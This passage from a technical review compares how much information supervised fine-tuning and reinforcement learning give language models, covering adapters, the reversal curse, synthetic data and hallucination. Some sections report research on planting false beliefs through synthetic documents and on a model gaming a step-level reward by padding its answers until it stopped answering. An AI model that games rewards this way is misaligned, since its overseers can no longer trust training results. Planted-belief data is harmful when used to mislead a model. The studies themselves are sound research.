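The correct answer contains at least as much information as the verdict, because anyone who knows the answer can mark every attempt. When the success rate is above 0.5, the formulas give a higher figure for the verdict, but this doesn't mean that RL's signal carries more information. At a success rate of 0.9, for example, they give 0.15 bits for the answer and 0.47 for the verdict. The answer formula measures surprise at an answer the model was already likely to give, while the verdict formula is an average that includes rare and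 surprising failures.

*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a test of this case, in which a network had to memorise one random value out of $N$. When the training data contained the value, the network needed two episodes whatever $N$ was. With a right-or-wrong reward, it needed 19 episodes for $N=10$, 129 for $N=100$ and 599 for $N=500$. If every guess had supplied a full bit, seven guesses would have been enough for $N=100$, so the low success rate mattered far more than the one-bit limit. The networks were small, and a similar experiment on a language model failed for both kinds of training; only 3 of 120 runs learned the task.

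### Information per unit of computation

Toby Ord's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025) compares how much information pretraining and RL provide for the same amount of training. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries about 16 bits for a model that knows nothing about text, and Ord estimates that it carries about 3 bits during most of pretraining. In RL, a reasoning model may write more than 10,000 tokens before it receives one verdict, so it gets less than 0.0001 bits per token. On long tasks, where an AI agent may write a million tokens, it gets less than one millionth of a bit per token. Ord concludes that moving from pretraining to RL cuts the information available per hour of training by a factor of 1,000 to 1,000,000.

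A pass-or-fail verdict carries even less information when the model rarely succeeds. Suppose every tenfold rise in the success rate takes about the same amount of pretraining. The climb from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10 then has four equal stages, and during the first three a verdict carries at most 0.08 bits on average. RL would be efficient only near the end, when the model is already fairly good at the task. On this view, RL appears to do little except elicit existing abilities because a model that nearly lacks an ability hardly learns it from RL.

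Problem difficulty matters in practice. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten open models with GRPO and found that training failed when the problems were too hard for the model to explore. Developers can avoid some of the inefficiency by choosing problems the model solves about half the time, or by using SFT first to raise its success rate.

Despite its low efficiency, RL could still deliver a lot of information in total. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained by RL, made 5.3 million attempts during training. At one bit each, those attempts could carry enough information for about 400,000 registry codes. At the success rate of a blind guess, they would find only about 530. The shortfall comes from how rarely a model guesses something it has no information about, rather than from the one-bit limit.

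### What small adapters can absorb

The counts so far are of offered bits, the most that a training signal could supply. Absorbed bits end up in the weights, and useful bits improve performance on the task. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) makes a related distinction between the information an agent seeks and the information it retains. Researchers can limit the absorbed bits by training only a small adapter, because its few weights can store only a limited amount of information.

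Thinking Machines trained Llama-3.1-8B with a simple policy gradient on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of mathematics problems. It compared full training with LoRA adapters of different ranks, tuning the learning rate for each. An adapter's rank is the number of columns in matrix $B$ and of rows in matrix $A$. Adapters of rank 1, the smallest possible, matched the peak accuracy of full training to within the noise of RL. But in SFT, low-rank adapters fell behind full training once the data exceeded their capacity.

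The MATH run used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, so at 1 bit per attempt its rewards carried at most 320,000 bits. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights and could hold about 6 million bits, at the 2 bits per weight that Allen-Zhu and Li measured for stored facts. At 1 bit per token, 10,000 written solutions of 1,000 tokens each would carry about 10 million bits, more than the adapter could store.

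The argument from bits predicts these results, but they could also arise because a model that already knows how to do mathematics needs only a simple change to improve at it. Gernitis tried to separate the two explanations in *Does LoRA Rank Requirement Scale with Reward Density?*, a Stanford student project. If the number of bits determines how large an adapter must be, a reward with more bits should need a higher rank. Gernitis trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on MATH with the same GRPO code and three kinds of reward: one verdict per attempt, a score for each reasoning step, and a teacher's score for every token.

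Rank 1 was enough in all three cases. With one verdict per attempt, the rank-1 adapter reached 55.0% and full training 55.3%. With a teacher's score for every token, they reached 42.7% and 42.0%. Gernitis concludes that the dynamics of training, rather than information, determine the rank required. That is probably too strong, because each run had only 1,600 attempts of at most 1,536 tokens, or at most about 2.5 million in total, and many of the teacher's scores may have given the student little information. Even the densest reward may not have carried enough to fill a rank-1 adapter. Still, the result shows that a small adapter's success is weak evidence about how many bits a reward carries.

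In *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR*, however, Yin, Wu and colleagues (2025) found rank 1 insufficient. They trained a 1.5-billion-weight reasoning model and averaged its scores over six mathematics benchmarks. The rank-1 adapter scored 40.5%, no better than the model before this training, while rank 32 reached 42.5% and full training 44.9%. The researchers infer that RL needs a minimum capacity.

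However, Yin and colleagues did not tune the learning rate separately for each rank, and Thinking Machines found that LoRA works best at about ten times the learning rate of full training. Their scores also do not rise steadily with capacity. Rank 16 scored higher than rank 32, and a rank-32 variant of LoRA called DoRA scored 46.6%, above full training. Poor tuning seems a likelier explanation than too little capacity, especially because *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR* (2026) found that the rank-1 part of the weight change carried the improvement in reasoning even when RL trained more than that part.

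### Training with 13 weights

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, made the adapter much smaller. Their method, TinyLoRA, uses a singular value decomposition to find the main directions in each frozen weight matrix, $W\approx U\Sigma V^\top$. It then adds $U\Sigma M V^\top$ to the frozen matrix, where $M$ is a small mixing matrix:

$$M = v_1P_1 + v_2P_2 + \dots + v_uP_u$$

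The matrices $P_1,\dots,P_u$ are random and fixed, and training adjusts only the $u$ numbers $v_1,\dots,v_u$. Different layers can share these numbers, so the whole model can have as few as one trained weight.

With 13 trained weights, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 91% on GSM8K after RL and 83% after SFT. With 120 weights, the scores were 95% and 84%. The RL run went through 7,500 problems three times with four attempts at each, so its 90,000 attempts provided at most 90,000 bits of reward information. The 13 weights took up 16 bits each, for a total of 208 bits, and choosing the best of seven learning rates could add just under three bits. Whatever the model gained from RL therefore fits in less than 211 bits.

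The size of the RL gain is unclear because the paper gives conflicting figures for the untrained model. The text gives a baseline of 76%, which would make the gain 15 percentage points. The results table gives baselines of 88.2% for the 7-billion-weight model and 76.0% for the 3-billion-weight one. If the table is right, the gain is about 3 points.

The 88.2% baseline is doubtful. Morris and colleagues took it from Zeng and colleagues, who report it for Qwen2.5-7B before instruction tuning. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024) gives 91.6% for the instruction-tuned version without further training, and compared with that figure, RL with 13 weights added nothing.

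Prompts and grading rules differ between these reports, so differences between their scores are unreliable. A model may also start with a low score because it writes answers in a format the grader rejects, which RL would quickly correct. The 3-billion-parameter model fits this explanation, since full training raised its score from 76.0% to 87.0%, but Qwen reported 86.7% for the model before this training.

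The results on harder tests have the same problem. The model trained with 13 weights averaged 50.1% over six benchmarks, but the comparison figures, 40.3% before training and 55.2% after full training, again come from Zeng and colleagues' experiments on the ordinary model. The 13-weight model scored 74.6% on MATH-500, a 500-problem sample from MATH. Qwen's report gives the instruction-tuned model 75.5% on MATH before any of this training.

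The 8-point gap between RL and SFT at 13 weights does not depend on the baseline, but the two runs differed in more than the loss. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that the model learned from the dataset's answers in SFT and from its own in RL. If the untrained model scores about 91%, SFT lowered its accuracy by 8 points. Leaving all 13 weights at zero would have preserved the original score, so the adapter's limited capacity would not explain the drop. More likely, the model began to copy a style of solution that suited it less well.

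The result also depends heavily on the model. Morris and colleagues found that Llama models needed about ten times as many trained weights as Qwen models for the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five. In *How Low Can You Go* (2026), TinyLoRA at its smallest settings changed accuracy by at most 1.9 points on Llama, Mistral and DeepSeek models. Ordinary LoRA at rank 32 raised the GSM8K scores of the Llama and Mistral models by about 19 points. RL could therefore improve these models, but apparently not along TinyLoRA's few random directions.

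Thinking Machines used Llama for its main RL experiments because Qwen's pretraining included data that improves its mathematics. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge needed for GSM8K may already be in the model, and that training may only have to change the style of its answers, for example by making them longer. A few hundred bits could encode that change, but not an entirely new method for solving word problems, unless the method could be described very briefly in terms of what the model already knew.

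*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) uses TinyLoRA's small updates to derive guarantees about performance on new problems. An update that takes fewer bits to describe can store fewer memorised answers, so the guarantee can be tighter.

### Rewards with more bits

The one-bit limit applies to a right-or-wrong reward at the end of an attempt. Thinking Machines points out that RL is not inherently limited this way, since other algorithms could learn much more from each attempt. For example, a model might learn to predict the output of a program it runs, which could contain thousands of bits.

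Partial credit also raises the limit. A reward with eight possible values can carry up to 3 bits, and one stored as a 32-bit number could in theory carry 32, although Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits. Scoring each reasoning step separately multiplies the limit by the number of steps. On-policy distillation scores every token, so the available information grows with the length of the response.

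A training signal that carries more information does not always lead to more learning. In the test with small networks, a network rewarded according to how close each guess was needed about 7,000 episodes to find the value for $N=10$, compared with 19 for the right-or-wrong reward. For larger sizes, it never finished within 10,000 episodes. The network had found ways to earn partial credit without reaching the target.

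Gernitis saw a similar failure when rewarding each reasoning step. Accuracy rose from 37.5% to about 48% and then fell to zero. The scoring model judged whether each step looked promising, without seeing the correct answer, and the training code added up the scores. The student could therefore raise its total score by writing more steps, and eventually it filled the response with them and never gave an answer. The teacher's scores for every token, which rewarded resemblance to the teacher rather than correct answers, caused no such collapse but raised accuracy only to 43%, compared with 52% for the single verdict.

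### Few bits, but about the task

The strongest objection to the argument from bits is that it ignores how valuable the information is. SFT trains on everything in a demonstration, which includes the steps that solve the problem but also the wording, the layout and perhaps a few mistakes. A pass-or-fail verdict in RL carries at most one bit, but that bit is about whether the attempt succeeded. RL may therefore have a much higher signal-to-noise ratio, even though it has far less signal in total.

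Suppose half of a model's attempts begin with "First" and half with "Let", and both kinds succeed equally often. Their average advantages are the same, so over many attempts the updates for the two words cancel out. If the demonstrations in an SFT dataset all begin with "First", each one pushes the model towards that word, whether or not it helps. Morris and colleagues argue that SFT needs larger adapters because it has to store such irrelevant details along with the useful ones.

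A method can compute a loss on every token without supplying new information on every token. Rejection-sampling fine-tuning, for example, computes an SFT loss on each token of the model's own correct attempts. The model wrote those tokens, so the only outside information is which attempts the marking program accepted. If the program accepted all of them, the expected first update would be zero. SFT has its large advantage in bits only when the text comes from a source other than the model being trained.

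RL can work quickly even though its training signal carries little information. Zeng and colleagues used only about 8,000 problems to train each model, yet DeepSeek-Math-7B rose from 28.4% to 78.5% on GSM8K. If the model already had most of what it needed, a small amount of relevant information would be enough to produce this gain. This is consistent with the claim that RL mainly elicits what is already there, but leaves open what RL could do for a model that started with less of what it needed.

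RL's signal contains some noise. The effects of irrelevant choices cancel only on average, so in a single batch, attempts that begin with "First" may do better by chance. A long attempt contains thousands of choices that all receive the same reward. An attempt can also reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, which the update then reinforces.

Ord guesses that the small amount of information in RL's training signal may limit how far improvement spreads to other tasks, though it may not limit how good a model becomes at the tasks it trains on. He draws on earlier game-playing systems, which became superhuman at one game but learned little that helped with another. Developers also choose the tasks for RL. Pretraining covers thousands of subjects that no developer chose, so a better score on one test used to indicate progress on many.

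RL's advantage in signal to noise is also much larger for skills than for facts. A written solution to a mathematics problem may contain hundreds of bits of wording and only a few that matter for the answer. A training example for Oskelby contains four digits, and the model must learn all of them. RL has almost nothing to filter out, so its cleaner signal does not make up for the 10,000 guesses.

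## Supervised fine-tuning on new facts

One supervised example contains all 13.3 bits of Oskelby's registry code, but a model may learn to reproduce the example and still be unable to use the fact. Suppose the training pair is "What is Oskelby's registry code?" and "7304". The loss depends only on how likely the model is to give 7304 after that exact question. Whether the model can also answer "Which code does the registry list for Oskelby?" depends on how similarly it represents the two questions.

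A model can learn a new fact at three levels. It recalls the training text if it answers the question it was trained on. It recalls the fact under rephrasing if it also answers new wordings of that question. It can use the fact in reasoning if it can derive other answers from the code, such as which of two towns has the higher code, or which town has the code 7304. SFT reaches the first level fairly easily, but the other two depend mostly on what else is in the training data.

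### The reversal curse

The best-known failure occurs when a question reverses the order of the training sentences. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about invented celebrities, whose names they had paired at random with descriptions. For some celebrities the name always came first, and for others the description did. When a question reversed the order, the models were no more likely to produce the right answer than a random one, according to *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024).

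The training loss explains why a model fine-tuned on a fact in one direction often can't recall it in the other. In the sentence "Oskelby's code is 7304", the model learns to predict 7304 from the words before it, which include "Oskelby". When "Oskelby" is the target, 7304 has not appeared yet, so no update raises the probability of "Oskelby" given 7304. The problem is specific to facts stored in the weights. If the sentence is in the prompt, a model can usually answer in either direction because both parts are in its context.

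Researchers have worked around the reversal curse by training the missing direction. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, train on every text both forwards and backwards, keeping names intact, and report far better results on reversal tasks for the same amount of computation. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) compared Llama with GLM, a model that learned to fill gaps in text using the words on both sides. On one reversal task, GLM scored about 80% and Llama 0%, and a modified fine-tuning objective raised Llama's score by about 70 points. Ordinary next-token training still has the problem, so the data must state a fact in both directions for the model to learn both.

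### Why varied restatements help

The same reasoning applies to other uses of a fact. If a document states that 7304 belongs to Oskelby, or that Oskelby's code is higher than its neighbour's, next-token training also trains the model on those uses. Synthetic continued pretraining applies this idea by having a language model expand a small set of documents into a much larger one before training begins.

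In *Synthetic continued pretraining*, Yang, Band and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 3 8B on text generated from 265 articles and short books totalling 1.3 million tokens. Their method, EntiGraph, prompts a language model to list the people, places and concepts in a document, then to write passages about how pairs and triples of them are related. GPT-4 Turbo produced 455 million tokens this way. After training on these tokens, Llama 3 8B answered 56.2% of four-choice questions about the source texts correctly without access to the texts, up from 39.5%.

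Training on the original text lowered the score below 39.5%. Yang and colleagues suggest that the narrow material harmed the model's general language ability and that each fact appeared in too few forms. Training on paraphrases of the books helped, but the gains were smaller and slower than with EntiGraph. The model without this training scored 60.4% when a search system added relevant passages to its prompt, so EntiGraph's improvement was about 80% as large as retrieval's.

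The synthetic text contains almost no new information about the books, and Yang and colleagues argue that it rearranges what is there. In their simplified mathematical model, the source states some relations between pairs of entities, and a language model memorises only the pairs it trains on. If the source connects A to B and B to C, the model does not learn the connection between A and C until a synthetic passage spells it out. After $t$ passages, the share of pairs it knows is approximately

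$$\text{Acc}(t)\approx p+C\left(1-\sum_k \mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\right)$$

Here $p$ is the share of pairs that the source states directly, and $C$ is the share that a reader could deduce from it. Some kinds of deduction appear in more passages than others, so $\mu(k)$ is the proportion of deductions that are of kind $k$, and $a_k$ is the chance that one passage supplies a given deduction of that kind. The curve rises quickly at first and flattens as $t$ grows, and it never exceeds the share of pairs that the source states or implies. It fits the measured accuracies closely.

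In this account, the text generator makes the inferences and the trained model memorises them. The results therefore do not show that Llama learned to combine facts itself, and part of the gain may come from GPT-4's greater ability. That ability cannot be the whole explanation, because *Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) also reports improvements when Llama 3.1 8B trained on text it had generated itself.

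Han and colleagues compared training on synthetic questions and answers with training on synthetic documents written in three different ways, using up to 700 million tokens. Each method on its own levelled off below retrieval. A half-and-half mixture of questions and documents, generated by a 70-billion-parameter model, kept improving and reached 67.0%, a relative gain of about 2.6% over retrieval. Han and colleagues suggest that documents mainly supply facts, while questions mainly teach the model how to recall them.

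They tested this by replacing the questions about the books with questions about medical records. Training on the book documents mixed with medical questions still worked better than training on the book documents alone, even though the medical questions contained nothing about the books. Questions about the books worked better still, so they supplied some facts too. This suggests that some apparent failures to store a fact are failures to retrieve it, and that a small amount of practice on other facts can improve retrieval.

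Such methods can also work on a large scale. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges et al., 2025) introduced Active Reading, in which a model devises its own strategies for studying a document and uses them to write training text. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way on the source documents scored 66% on a Wikipedia-based subset of SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. Plain fine-tuning scored about 16%, judging by the reported relative gain.

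Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of variety most directly in *Believe It or Not*. They kept the number of training documents at 40,000 and changed only how many different prompts were used to generate them. More variety made little difference when they asked the model directly about a fact, but it greatly improved performance on tasks that depended on the fact indirectly. Paraphrases are thus enough for the model to recall a fact when the question is reworded, but reasoning with the fact seems to require training on documents that apply it in many settings.

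### How firmly planted facts hold

Slocum and colleagues studied how to make a model treat a false statement as true. For each of 24 false statements, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which the statement holds, had a language model produce news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world, and trained Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The statements ranged from plausible recent events to the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law.

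They compared this method, synthetic document fine-tuning, with putting the same fact in the model's instructions, using the most effective of 20 persuasive prompts for each fact. Both methods led the model to use the fact in indirectly related tasks. For example, after learning that cakes bake at 450°F, it would write that temperature into the code for a smart oven.

The difference between prompted and trained models appeared when the fact was challenged. Prompted models often gave it up when a second model argued against it over several turns, or when they were instructed to answer from first principles. Trained models mostly kept it, and some argued back with details from the synthetic documents. In a separate test on a reasoning model, up to 1,200 tokens of extra thinking made almost no difference.

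Facts that contradicted basic knowledge were much less stable. The model trained on the inverse cube law applied it in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to find errors in a text that stated it. Standard truth probes of the model's activations classified most planted facts as true. Stricter probes, trained to pick out planted falsehoods, detected most of them but missed every one about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

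Planting a fact this way took between 2,000 and 10,000 documents, or one to five million tokens. The Oskelby code might take only a single example, but these facts came with detailed backgrounds, and most had to replace something the model already knew. Slocum and colleagues also found that the probability the model assigned to a false answer before training predicted fairly well whether the planting would succeed.

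The advantage of training over prompting could come from having the fact in the weights or from a learned habit of treating statements as established knowledge. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (Sutradhar and Roger, 2026) partly separates the two. The researchers trained Qwen3-8B on documents about false facts, with a tag before each document stating the fact, and then tested it with a tag stating a fact that was not in the training data. On simple questions, the share of responses that acted on the new fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 65% with 100 training facts and 86% with 10,000.

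That training could not have stored the test facts, so it must have taught a general way of handling whatever the tag contained. On causal questions and rough estimates, the model did nearly as well as models trained on each fact separately, except for events after its training data ended. It was more likely than they were to back down when a user challenged it, so some of the resistance to challenges seems to depend on training on the fact itself.

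Training a model on invented facts can also change its beliefs about things the documents never mention. In *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained the chat version of Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents about invented companies and products. This raised the probability it gave to the Tyrell Corporation, a company from the film *Blade Runner*, being real from 3% to 53%. When they instead trained the pretrained version on the same documents and added the resulting weight change to the chat version, the probability was 18%, while beliefs about the invented companies and products were just as strong. Much of the drift therefore depends on which version of the model is trained, and it is not an unavoidable result of learning the new facts.

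### Unknown facts and hallucination

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether learning new facts damages a model's knowledge of old ones. They first sorted factual questions by how well Google's PaLM 2-S could already answer them. They asked the model each question with ten different sets of worked examples, collecting 170 answers per question, and classified a fact as unknown if none was correct. This test is fairly strict, since 170 independent failures would put the success rate below about 1.7% with 95% confidence.

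They then fine-tuned the model on training sets of the same size with different proportions of unknown facts, and tested it on other questions. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones, even though unlikely tokens get stronger updates. This is because the same small change in how the model answers helps with all the known facts, while each unknown fact needs a change of its own.

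When half the training examples were unknown, accuracy on the test questions peaked at 43.0%, before the model had learned most of the unknown facts. After 50 passes through the data, it had learned them all, but accuracy had fallen to 38.8%. A model trained only on unknown facts did worse. On questions whose answers it had known best, its accuracy fell from a peak of 95.6% to 55.8%.

The damage was close to linear. Gekhman and colleagues fitted the equation

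$$\text{Accuracy}=36.9+7.3\,\frac{N_{\text{known}}}{|D|}-8.3\,\frac{N_{\text{unknown}}}{|D|}$$

where each $N$ counts the training examples of that type that the model has learned so far and $|D|$ is the size of the training set. If half the set is unknown, learning all of it costs about 4.2 points, which matches the measured fall. Stopping early avoided most of the harm, but it also meant that the model learned few of the new facts.

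Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, found a similar pattern in five Llama models, even with a single pass through the data. Performance peaked at 240 examples. Llama-3-8B scored 8.9 points lower after training on 1,920 facts it had never recalled correctly before than after training on 240 such facts. It scored 57.5% after training on 1,920 facts it had recalled in a quarter to a half of attempts, compared with 45.5% for the 1,920 never-recalled facts. They also report a drop of nearly 14 points, but this seems to compare 1,920 never-recalled facts with 240 partly known ones, so it combines the effects of quantity and familiarity.

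Ye and colleagues then restored the weights that had changed most to their original values. They could undo up to 90% of the updates without reducing performance, and in some cases performance improved by more than 10%. Most of the weight changes therefore did not improve the model's knowledge, and some of them caused the errors.

### Interference or a habit of guessing

Researchers disagree about why this happens. One explanation is that SFT on unknown facts trains the model to give confident answers that its existing knowledge does not support, so it learns to answer whether or not it has the relevant knowledge. The other is interference, in which storing a new fact alters the weights that hold old ones.

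Gekhman and colleagues favour the first explanation because the damage spread to types of question that were not in the training data. For example, training on where places are located could lead to more errors about who founded an organisation. When they replaced the answers to unknown questions with "I don't know", accuracy on the questions the model answered stayed at 61.8% however long they trained. However, this change removed the new facts as well as the guessing, so we would expect the same result if interference caused the damage.

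In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) varied the interference while holding the guessing constant. They taught Qwen2.5-1.5B to place invented locations in real countries. Some locations had names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". In both cases the model had to learn answers it could not have known, and it learned all of them.

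With a million new facts, the name-like locations cut accuracy on facts the model had known by 39 points from its peak, while the random identifiers cut it by 4 points at most. With 10,000 facts, they also tried names in which random tokens replaced one or two of the pieces. The loss grew steadily with the similarity between the model's internal representations of the new locations and of real cities before training:

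| Type of invented location | Similarity to real cities | Loss of accuracy on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifier | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name with two random tokens | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name with one random token | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Name built from real pieces | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A simple model of memory predicts this order. Suppose the network stores facts in a matrix $W$. Each subject $x$ has an internal representation $k_x$, each answer $y$ has an output direction $u_y$, and the score for $y$ as an answer about $x$ is $u_y^\top W k_x$. A training step on a new fact with subject $j$ and answer $a$ changes the scores for an old subject $h$ by

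$$\eta\,\langle u_y,\;u_a-\bar u\rangle\,\langle k_j,\;k_h\rangle$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\bar u$ is the average output direction under the model's current prediction. The last factor measures the overlap between the two subjects. Learning that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also pushes Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. A random identifier has less overlap, so learning it has less effect on Milan. Earlier work described in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) found a related effect, with newly learned answers becoming more likely even in irrelevant contexts.

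The comparison does not completely rule out a habit of guessing. Random identifiers look unlike ordinary names, so a model might learn to guess only when it sees one. But the model had answered the old facts in this test correctly every time, and a habit of guessing does not explain why it would replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

Kaplan and colleagues also prevented most of the loss of old facts while still teaching the model new ones. In an experiment with 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown real facts, ordinary SFT reduced accuracy on other known facts by about 15 points from its peak. Penalizing the model for departing from an earlier copy's output probabilities reduced the drop to about 2 points, and the model still learned almost as many new facts. They call this self-distillation, although here the earlier copy has no extra information in its prompt. Penalizing changes to the weights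 did not have the same benefit.

The evidence for a habit of guessing is stronger when the questions concern things the model never knew. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) limited the training answers to what the model could already recall. Their method, Recall Rewrite, splits each answer into claims. A stronger model writes five questions about each factual claim, and the model to be trained answers each question twice. The claim counts as known if at least two questions receive a matching answer and no more than two receive a contradictory one. The stronger model then rewrites the training answer without the unknown claims, or turns it into a refusal if too little remains.

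Becker and colleagues applied this to 3,468 training conversations for Qwen3-4B and then asked the model for biographies of 500 people. The share of its claims that a fact-checking system could support rose from 36.0% with ordinary SFT to 56.2%. But the model refused to write 252 of the biographies, compared with 4 after ordinary SFT, and the number of supported claims fell from 5,061 to 2,561. Unsupported claims, calculated from these figures, fell much further, from about 9,000 to about 2,000. A widely used score that counts every refusal as fully accurate rose from 34.1 to 76.4, which greatly overstates the improvement in what the model wrote.

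A more controlled test changed only the proportion of known claims among the factual claims in the training answers. Every version used the same prompts and contained 1,777 answers and 302 refusals.

| Known claims in training | Supported claims in biographies | Biographies refused, of 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 51.8% | 214 |
| 50% | 39.5% | 13 |
| 0% | 39.1% | 4 |

The number of refusals after training differed greatly between versions, although the training data contained similar numbers of refusals. This is probably because refusals teach the model when to refuse only if the other training answers stay within what it knows. Raising the share of unknown claims from half to all hardly changed the share of supported claims. Answer length also varied somewhat between versions, but this seems unlikely to explain such a large change in refusals.

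FLAME, an earlier method, trains a model on its own answers to factual questions, on the assumption that a model's own text stays within its knowledge. In Becker and colleagues' comparison, 34.0% of the claims in biographies written by the FLAME-trained model were supported, slightly below the share for ordinary SFT, probably because the model's own answers already contained invented claims.

The two explanations therefore seem to account for different errors. Interference best explains why a model forgets that Milan is in Italy, and a habit of guessing best explains why it makes up a career for someone it has never read about. Calling both errors hallucination exaggerates the disagreement. Kaplan and colleagues' penalty protects old answers but doesn't train the model to say when it doesn't know. Recall Rewrite encourages the model to do this, but it teaches no new facts. Teaching a model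 new facts with the penalty and then asking it about unfamiliar people would show how much guessing remains once interference is mostly gone.

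## Reinforcement learning and the recall of facts

RL could teach a model a fact it lacks or make a stored fact easier to recall. Teaching a new fact depends on the model making a lucky guess, as with the Oskelby code. Making a stored fact easier to recall requires no such guess, and the few bits in a reward might be enough, but this is useful only if models fail to recall facts they have stored.

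### Stored facts that a model fails to recall

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for such facts in 13 models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article text up to the answer and had it finish the sentence or answer a question about it, without reasoning first. The model passed if it was right more than half the time on either task. To test recall, they removed the article text and asked four questions, two in each direction. The model had to be right more than half the time on all four.

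By this test, the strongest models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, had stored 95% to 98% of the facts. They still failed to recall 26% to 34% of the facts when they had to answer directly, and 11% to 12% when they could write out their reasoning first. In models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that the models had failed to recall directly, but only 5% to 20% of the facts they had not stored. The article text may have helped the models guess some answers, although Calderon and colleagues tried to leave out facts that were easy to guess.

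Most models also produced fewer correct answers to reversed questions than to direct ones. When they could choose from a list, however, they did at least as well on reversed questions as on direct ones. For facts from pretraining, part of the reversal curse may therefore be a failure of recall.

Repeated sampling can miss stored facts too. *Inside-Out* (2025) drew 1,000 answers to each question and measured how highly the model scored each candidate answer internally. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 answers were wrong. For 9%, the internal score ranked the correct answer above every wrong candidate, although the model had never produced it. Some of these rankings could be luck, especially where there were few wrong candidates.

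### Training recall with a reward

In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested whether RL makes stored facts easier to recall. They used GRPO, with five attempts per question, to train three models with 7 to 8 billion weights on factual questions. The models had to answer with a single name or phrase, without looking anything up or writing any reasoning. A larger model, Qwen2.5-72B, compared each answer with the correct one and gave a reward of 1 or 0. The researchers removed every test question they found to concern the same fact as a training question, so memorising the training answers would not raise the test score.

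On Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia, RL raised accuracy by 13 to 16 percentage points:

| Training | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 2 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2% | 22.8% | 21.4% |
| SFT | 29.5% | 25.4% | 23.7% |
| DPO | 30.5% | 23.1% | 22.9% |
| Repeated rejection-sampling fine-tuning | 36.7% | 25.3% | 27.0% |
| RL | 46.4% | 36.9% | 34.1% |

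SFT quickly learned the training answers, but this hardly helped with other facts. RL also clearly outperformed SFT on TriviaQA. On PopQA, which asks about a small number of relations such as a work's composer or a person's birthplace, SFT came close to RL. It raised Llama's score from 23.5% to 29.5%, while RL raised it to 31.4%. On Natural Questions, PPO, an older RL algorithm, did about as well as GRPO, and Qwen2.5-72B improved from 34.6% to 49.6%.

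Part of the measured gain comes from clearer answers. People checked 200 of the judging model's decisions and found that it never accepted a wrong answer, but it rejected 11 of 56 correct answers given before RL and only 5 of 64 given after. If those rates held for Llama on Natural Questions, its true accuracy would have risen from about 37.5% to 50.3%, a gain of 13 points instead of 16. Wording mattered even more when the reward required an exact match with the reference answer, and Llama then reached only 32.1%.

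Yang and colleagues examined which of the base model's errors RL corrected. They took test questions that the base model got wrong when it always chose the most likely next token, sampled 128 answers to each question from it, and counted the correct ones. The RL-trained model correctly answered about 52% of the questions with 9 to 16 correct samples and about 84% of those with at least 65. It correctly answered 6% to 13% even of the questions with no correct samples.

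After RL, one or two samples were about as likely to include a correct answer as 16 or 32 samples before it. With 256 samples, the gap between the two versions was much smaller. Yang and colleagues conclude that RL mainly takes correct answers that the model rarely gave and makes them its most likely ones. The result at 256 samples is not strong evidence by itself, because with so many attempts the model can also guess correctly by luck. The separation of training and test facts is better evidence, since the model could not have learned the test answers during RL. It may have become better at guessing, but that seems unlikely to explain a gain of this size on open-ended questions.

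No method worked on SimpleQA, where the base models answered only 4% to 5% of questions correctly. Llama fell from 5.4% to 4.7% after RL. Yang and colleagues attribute the failure to the scarcity of rewards, but this can't be the only reason, because models trained on the other datasets, where rewards were more common, didn't improve much on SimpleQA either. These small models had probably never stored most of the answers, or had stored them too weakly for a general improvement in recall to make them retrievable.

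### Questions with no correct answer in 128 samples

Yang and colleagues also trained models on separate groups of questions from Natural Questions and TriviaQA, sorted by how often the base model had answered them correctly in 128 samples. The groups were the same size. The hardest questions were the most useful:

| Correct answers in 128 samples | Share of the full RL gain recovered |
|---|---|
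| 0 | 83% |
| 3 to 64 | 70% |
| 65 or more | 31% |

The hardest questions, those with no correct sample, made up about 18% of the full training set, but the paper describes them as driving about 83% of the gain. That wording is easy to misread, because the shares for the three groups of questions add up to 184%. Each group can produce much of the same general improvement by itself, so the other groups could also supply part of that 83%.

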